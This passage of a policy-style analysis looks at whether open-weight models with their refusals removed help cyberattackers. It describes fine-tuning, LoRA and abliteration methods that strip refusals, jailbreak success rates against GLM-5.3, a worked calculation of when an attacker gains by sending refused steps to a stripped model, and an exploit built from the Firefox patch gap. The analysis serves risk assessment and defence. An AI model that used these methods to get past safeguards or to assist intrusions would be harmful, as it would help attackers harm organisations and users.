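An attacker who distrusts criminal sellers and doesn't want to risk a hosted account can download an open-weight model for free, often with the refusals already removed. Without refusals, p in the formula for effective access is close to 1, so whether the model is good enough depends mostly on how capable it is and whether the attacker can afford to run it.

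### Why refusals come off while most ability stays

A model learns almost everything it can do from huge amounts of text and from long practice at tasks such as programming. Late in training, developers use far less data to teach it to refuse, but the knowledge behind a refused answer stays in the weights, which is why jailbreaks work. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that such training mostly changes the first few words of an answer.

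Two 2023 papers showed that a little further training could cheaply undo a model's refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with most harmful requests. OpenAI ran that model on its own servers and could screen what customers trained it on, but Meta had no such control over Llama 2 once people had downloaded it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, retrained the largest version on one graphics processor for under $200. The retrained model refused about 1% of harmful requests and did about as well as before on general tasks.

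In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A model's internal activations at any moment form a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each model, a single direction in that space largely determined whether the model refused. When the researchers suppressed it, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones too. Suppressing it barely changed most scores for knowledge and mathematics but lowered scores on a test of truthfulness.

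In later tests, removing refusals sometimes weakened models more. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, compared several public tools on small open models. Depending on the tool and the model, the change in school mathematics scores ranged from a gain of 1.5 percentage points to a loss of 18.8. In *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, a hobbyist compared 12 versions of a small Google model with refusals removed. The version that refused least answered 89.8% of harmful test requests. The original model answered 21.0%, mostly requests about copyright and misinformation.

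That version lost only 0.7 points on the school mathematics questions it answered, but 8.1 points on a graduate-level science test and 14.3 on truthfulness. It also got stuck repeating its own reasoning about a quarter of the time. Someone chatting with the model can ask again, but an agent that gets stuck overnight may waste hours of rented computing time. Small models may suffer more from the change than large ones, so these losses are a poor guide to how much the strongest open model would lose.

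### Stripped models on offer

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reported in November 2026 that in July more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face were tagged as having had their refusals removed. Far fewer are worth an attacker's time, because many people remove refusals from the same popular model and publish slightly different results.

Download counts don't show how often attackers use these models either. In one Hugging Face listing, a stripped model (one with its refusals removed) with 8 billion parameters had 437,000 downloads. One person may download a model many times, and automated software may download it even more often. People also use stripped models for violent fiction, sexual role-play or malware analysis. The count excludes attackers who strip a model privately or copy one from a friend. The 8-billion-parameter model is also small enough to run on a home computer, and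 is far weaker than the open models that can write exploits.

A stronger model with its refusals removed went on sale openly at the end of August 2026. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), an article from a Taiwanese business outlet, reports that the startup Abliteration made it from GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released that month. Abliteration says the model keeps its reasoning, programming and agent abilities. The model won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, but it will do offensive security work. The startup appears to want customers frustrated with the safeguards on models such as Fable 5.

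Abliteration runs the model and lets customers' software connect to it, so buyers don't need their own hardware. According to the company's website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, it keeps no customer data by default, and its intended customers include security testers and defence contractors. A criminal who managed to sign up would get what the sellers of "uncensored" chatbots promise, but would have to trust a registered company that can close his account.

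Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, objected that an American company was selling dangerous abilities without oversight. The US government's voluntary framework for testing new models doesn't cover open-source ones, and no federal policy requires developers to include specific safeguards.

### Open models that refuse little to begin with

For much hacking work, an attacker may not need to remove the model's refusals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the previous GLM model, GLM-5.2, with its trained refusals in place (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The model never refused on ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit as an agent. It did refuse most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak.

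The exploit tasks didn't mention a malicious purpose, so GLM-5.2 seems to have refused the stated purpose more than the work itself. The unmodified model also refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in tests by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An attacker who leaves out the purpose can therefore get a lot of help from the unmodified model. Removing refusals matters more to someone who wants to state the purpose, or who runs an agent that may write the purpose into its own notes.

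GLM-5.3 was stronger than the earlier model but had similarly weak safeguards. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and security hardening, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A month after the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their results fit what CAISI and SaferAI had found for the earlier model.

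None of these tests measured a version with refusals removed, and CAISI states that it left such versions out. The claim that a stripped GLM-5.3 keeps its abilities comes from the company that sells it. This uncertainty matters less for routine exploit work, because an attacker can use the original model and switch to the stripped copy only after a refusal.

### How far behind the open models are

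Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones by finding the date when a closed model first did as well.

| Comparison | Best open model tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Lee and Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
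| Raschka, overall ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

The first two rows come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 short tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on the short tasks. One of the networks required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on that network until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. In 2025, AISI measured a wider gap of six to ten months.

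The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they were easier to attack than a well-defended company's. AISI also considers this comparison weaker than the one on short tasks because it used fewer networks. But if open models do fall further behind on long attacks, they are less useful to an attacker who wants an agent to carry out a whole break-in.

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157) and GPT-5.5 (162). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, scored 165. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 171. Some scores are based on only a few tests.

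Raschka (2026) calculated a shorter gap for overall ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. As of 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model came out in the meantime. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka compared only models that the public could use, so the gap to developers' in-house models is wider.

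Open models may also look better on public tests than they are, because test questions can end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Similarly, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, but the model did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished programming test.

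An attacker can't judge how much ability he gives up from the number of months open-weight models lag behind closed ones, because closed models sometimes improve in jumps. On ExploitBench, which CAISI used, models try to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into the most powerful exploits they can. Mythos Preview got 57.2% of the available points, and GLM-5.2, released about two months later, got 21.4%. About six weeks after that, CAISI scored Kimi K3 at 32%.

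Most attackers can't use Mythos, however, so their alternative to an open model is an ordinary account. When Fable's filters block a hacking request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. It scored 38.1% with its outer safeguards off, and a customer would presumably get less with them on. By the end of the summer, a criminal who wanted exploits could therefore get about as much from the best open model as from an ordinary Fable account, without risking a ban. The hosted models were still clearly better for work that the filters allow, such as sorting stolen documents or writing ordinary software.

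### What it takes to run one

The strongest open models are too large for a home computer. GLM-5.3 has about 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek. CAISI ran the model's predecessor, which has the same base model, at one byte per parameter. At that size, the weights alone take up about 700 gigabytes of memory. An H200, one of the Nvidia processors CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes. The weights would fill five H200s and leave no memory for running the model, so most people would use a server with eight. Renting that server at an assumed $3 per processor per hour would cost $24 an hour, or roughly $17,500 for a month of continuous use.

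Kimi K3 is much bigger, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to the investor Tunguz. At the same precision, it would fill about twenty H200s. Anyone can shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely, but its answers usually get worse as it shrinks.

These sums would deter a beginner, but not an extortion group that demands more than a million dollars from one victim. An attacker also needs the server only while using it, and can sometimes rent it at a victim's expense.

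Using an open model through a hosting company can cost much less than using Claude. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at their developers' prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek's model was weaker, but an attacker could make about seventy attempts with it for the price of one with Claude. The attacker would depend on a host that can see the requests, though open-model hosts may care less about them than Anthropic or OpenAI would.

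Willison notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Opus 5.5. The difference is a few dollars per million tokens, which matters much more to a group that wants to attack thousands of companies at once than it does for a single break-in.

Running a private model also takes some skill, including setting up the server, connecting the model to hacking tools and noticing when it goes wrong. A person who can already break into company networks can probably learn this in days, especially with a free attack framework, but a beginner probably can't.

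Hardware may become less of an obstacle for attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card lagged the best models by a year or less. If that pattern has continued and applies to hacking, a gaming computer could by early 2027 run models that hack as well as the best hosted models did in early 2026.

### A worked comparison

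Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff between a strong model that sometimes refuses and a weaker one that never does. Suppose an attack takes ten steps and needs an answer at each one, and neither model loses any quality, so q is 1. The strong, hosted model answers each step 95% of the time and would succeed 70% of the time if it never refused. The weaker model, which has had its refusals removed, answers every step and would succeed 50% of the time.

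Hosted model: 0.70 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.42

Stripped model: 0.50 × 1¹⁰ = 0.50

The attacker does better with the weaker, stripped model, even though the stronger hosted model refuses only one step in twenty. The two would do equally well if the hosted model answered about 96.7% of steps. At the one-in-twenty refusal rate, the hosted model is better for jobs of up to six steps and the stripped model is better for longer ones. The stripped model's advantage on long jobs would shrink if open models also fall further behind in ability as jobs get longer, as results on AISI's simulated networks suggest.

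As open models catch up, a hosted model has to refuse less and less to remain the attacker's better choice.

| Stripped model's success rate | Share of steps the hosted model must answer to match it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 91.9% |
| 40% | 94.6% |
| 50% | 96.7% |
| 60% | 98.5% |

Retries help an attacker using the hosted model a lot. If the model has a 95% chance of answering a step on a single attempt, and a second attempt has the same chance, the attacker gets 99.75% of steps answered and finishes about 68% of the time. Real refusals are seldom this random. A filter built to block a subject will usually block the second attempt too, although AISI did get past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

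Repeated attempts also make a ban more likely. Suppose the attacker retries as above but has a fixed chance at each step of permanently losing the account. At 2% per step, the hosted model still does better, with about a 56% chance of success. Above roughly 3%, the stripped model does better. A 3% risk would hardly matter to an attacker with spare accounts, because a ban would only delay him.

Removing refusals may also have damaged the stripped model. It would have to lose about 16% of its quality to fall to the hosted model's level of 0.42. Some of the small models in Young's comparison lost more than that in mathematics, but most models whose refusals were removed carefully lost far less.

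An attacker can also combine the two models by sending each step to the hosted model first and giving only the refused steps to the stripped one, as the Telegram hacker in Talos's logs did after failing to persuade his first model. If success depends equally on all ten steps, this combination succeeds about 69% of the time, almost exactly as often as the hosted model would if it never refused. The estimate is optimistic because the refused steps are likely to be the hardest ones, where the weaker model is most likely to fail. It also assumes that the refusals don't get the account banned. Still, a stripped model can be valuable to an attacker who would never want to rely on it for a whole job.

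### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Developers of open models can't stop people from removing refusals, but they can try to release a model that lacks the knowledge to do the dangerous work. In the formula, this lowers C instead of p, and removing refusals doesn't restore C.

The best evidence that filtering training data can work comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text about dangerous biology. The models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, which is far more training than it takes to undo refusals. But they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt, so a search tool could restore some of what the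 filter had removed.

In October 2026, Moonshot filtered material about cyberattacks out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Other improvements had raised the model's score on a hacking test to 90.5%, from its predecessor's 33%, and the filtering lowered it by about a tenth, to 81%. If the stripped model in the worked example lost the same share, it would succeed about 45% of the time and still beat the hosted model.

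Hacking is probably harder to filter out than biology because it overlaps so much with programming. A model that can read a large program, find out why it crashes and test a repair has most of the skills it needs to write an exploit. Z.ai described GLM-5.3's cybersecurity abilities as emergent, and said that all its gains over GLM-5.2 came from more post-training on the same base model. If Moonshot deleted every hacking manual from its training data, its models would still learn the programming skills that exploits require. A broader filter would make the models worse for programmers, who are Moonshot's main customers, and for defenders who need an open model as a fallback.

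A developer can also test before release how much damage a modified version could do. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Before the company published the weights, they trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, adding ability as well as removing refusals. The result was still weaker than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Compared with other open models, it added a little ability in biology but didn't substantially advance what was available. OpenAI released the weights partly because of these results.

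The method of OpenAI's test matters more now than its result, because today's open models are already more capable than the worst-case model in that test. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, a much later and stronger model than o3. A test like this also covers only the training methods the developer can think of at the time, and the weights stay public while those methods improve.

### Whether the damage has arrived

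Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects* and has long defended open models, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April as an open-weight model. He thought there would have been more break-ins, but as an acceleration of what was already happening. His evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered just as capable. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign of harm.

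A run of severe software flaws then became public within weeks, and people began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim on 30 October and largely stood by it, though nervously. He conceded that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period in which the whole industry has to change how it maintains software, at great expense. He also gave more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting disaster. He still thought others had exaggerated, but noted that he isn't a security expert.

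The October flaws are weak evidence against him. The best-known ones were in PHP, and The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers had found them with OpenAI and Google models, so they would have come to light even if no open model existed. A quiet month also doesn't support him much, because developers can't see attacks that use private models and many victims take months to discover a break-in. GLM-5.3 also scored slightly below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so the conditions he describes haven't quite been met.

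Security researcher Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks the danger lies less in brilliant exploits than in ordinary criminal work. Criminals already have people who sell access to victims, move money and trade attack tools. No single task holds most of them back, so a private agent that is fairly good at many tasks could help them more than one that excels at finding flaws. By this argument, GLM-5.2 was good enough in June, when it was still far behind on ExploitBench. It fits the routine work for which attackers have mostly used hosted models so far, but Saxe's argument holds only if those attackers find the open model good enough to switch.

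Open weights have benefits even if Lambert is wrong about the harm. AISI lists some that a hosted model can't offer. An organisation can keep its data in-house, adapt the model to its own work and count on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also needs access to the weights. Hugging Face relied on most of these advantages when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse an intrusion into its systems, and Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Uren (2026), who writes the security newsletter *Seriously Risky Business*, argues that open models have already caught up enough to make the debate over restricting Mythos pointless, and that organisations should focus on improving their security.

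AISI is cautious mainly because nobody can withdraw an open model once people have copied it. If a hosted model turns out to be too dangerous, its developer can add a filter or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. AISI therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

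That time is of little use if fixes reach users slowly. Mozilla publishes the source code of Firefox, so anyone can read a security fix before the update that contains it goes out. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for six Firefox releases. It turned them into working exploits for all six, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to copy files from their computer.

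Lambert points out that a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page and plan what to do with the files. Criminals have been solving both problems for decades. The exploit used to be the expensive part, and it stops working once users install the update. Mozilla could protect users by shortening the wait between publishing a fix and shipping it, which would help whichever model the attacker had.
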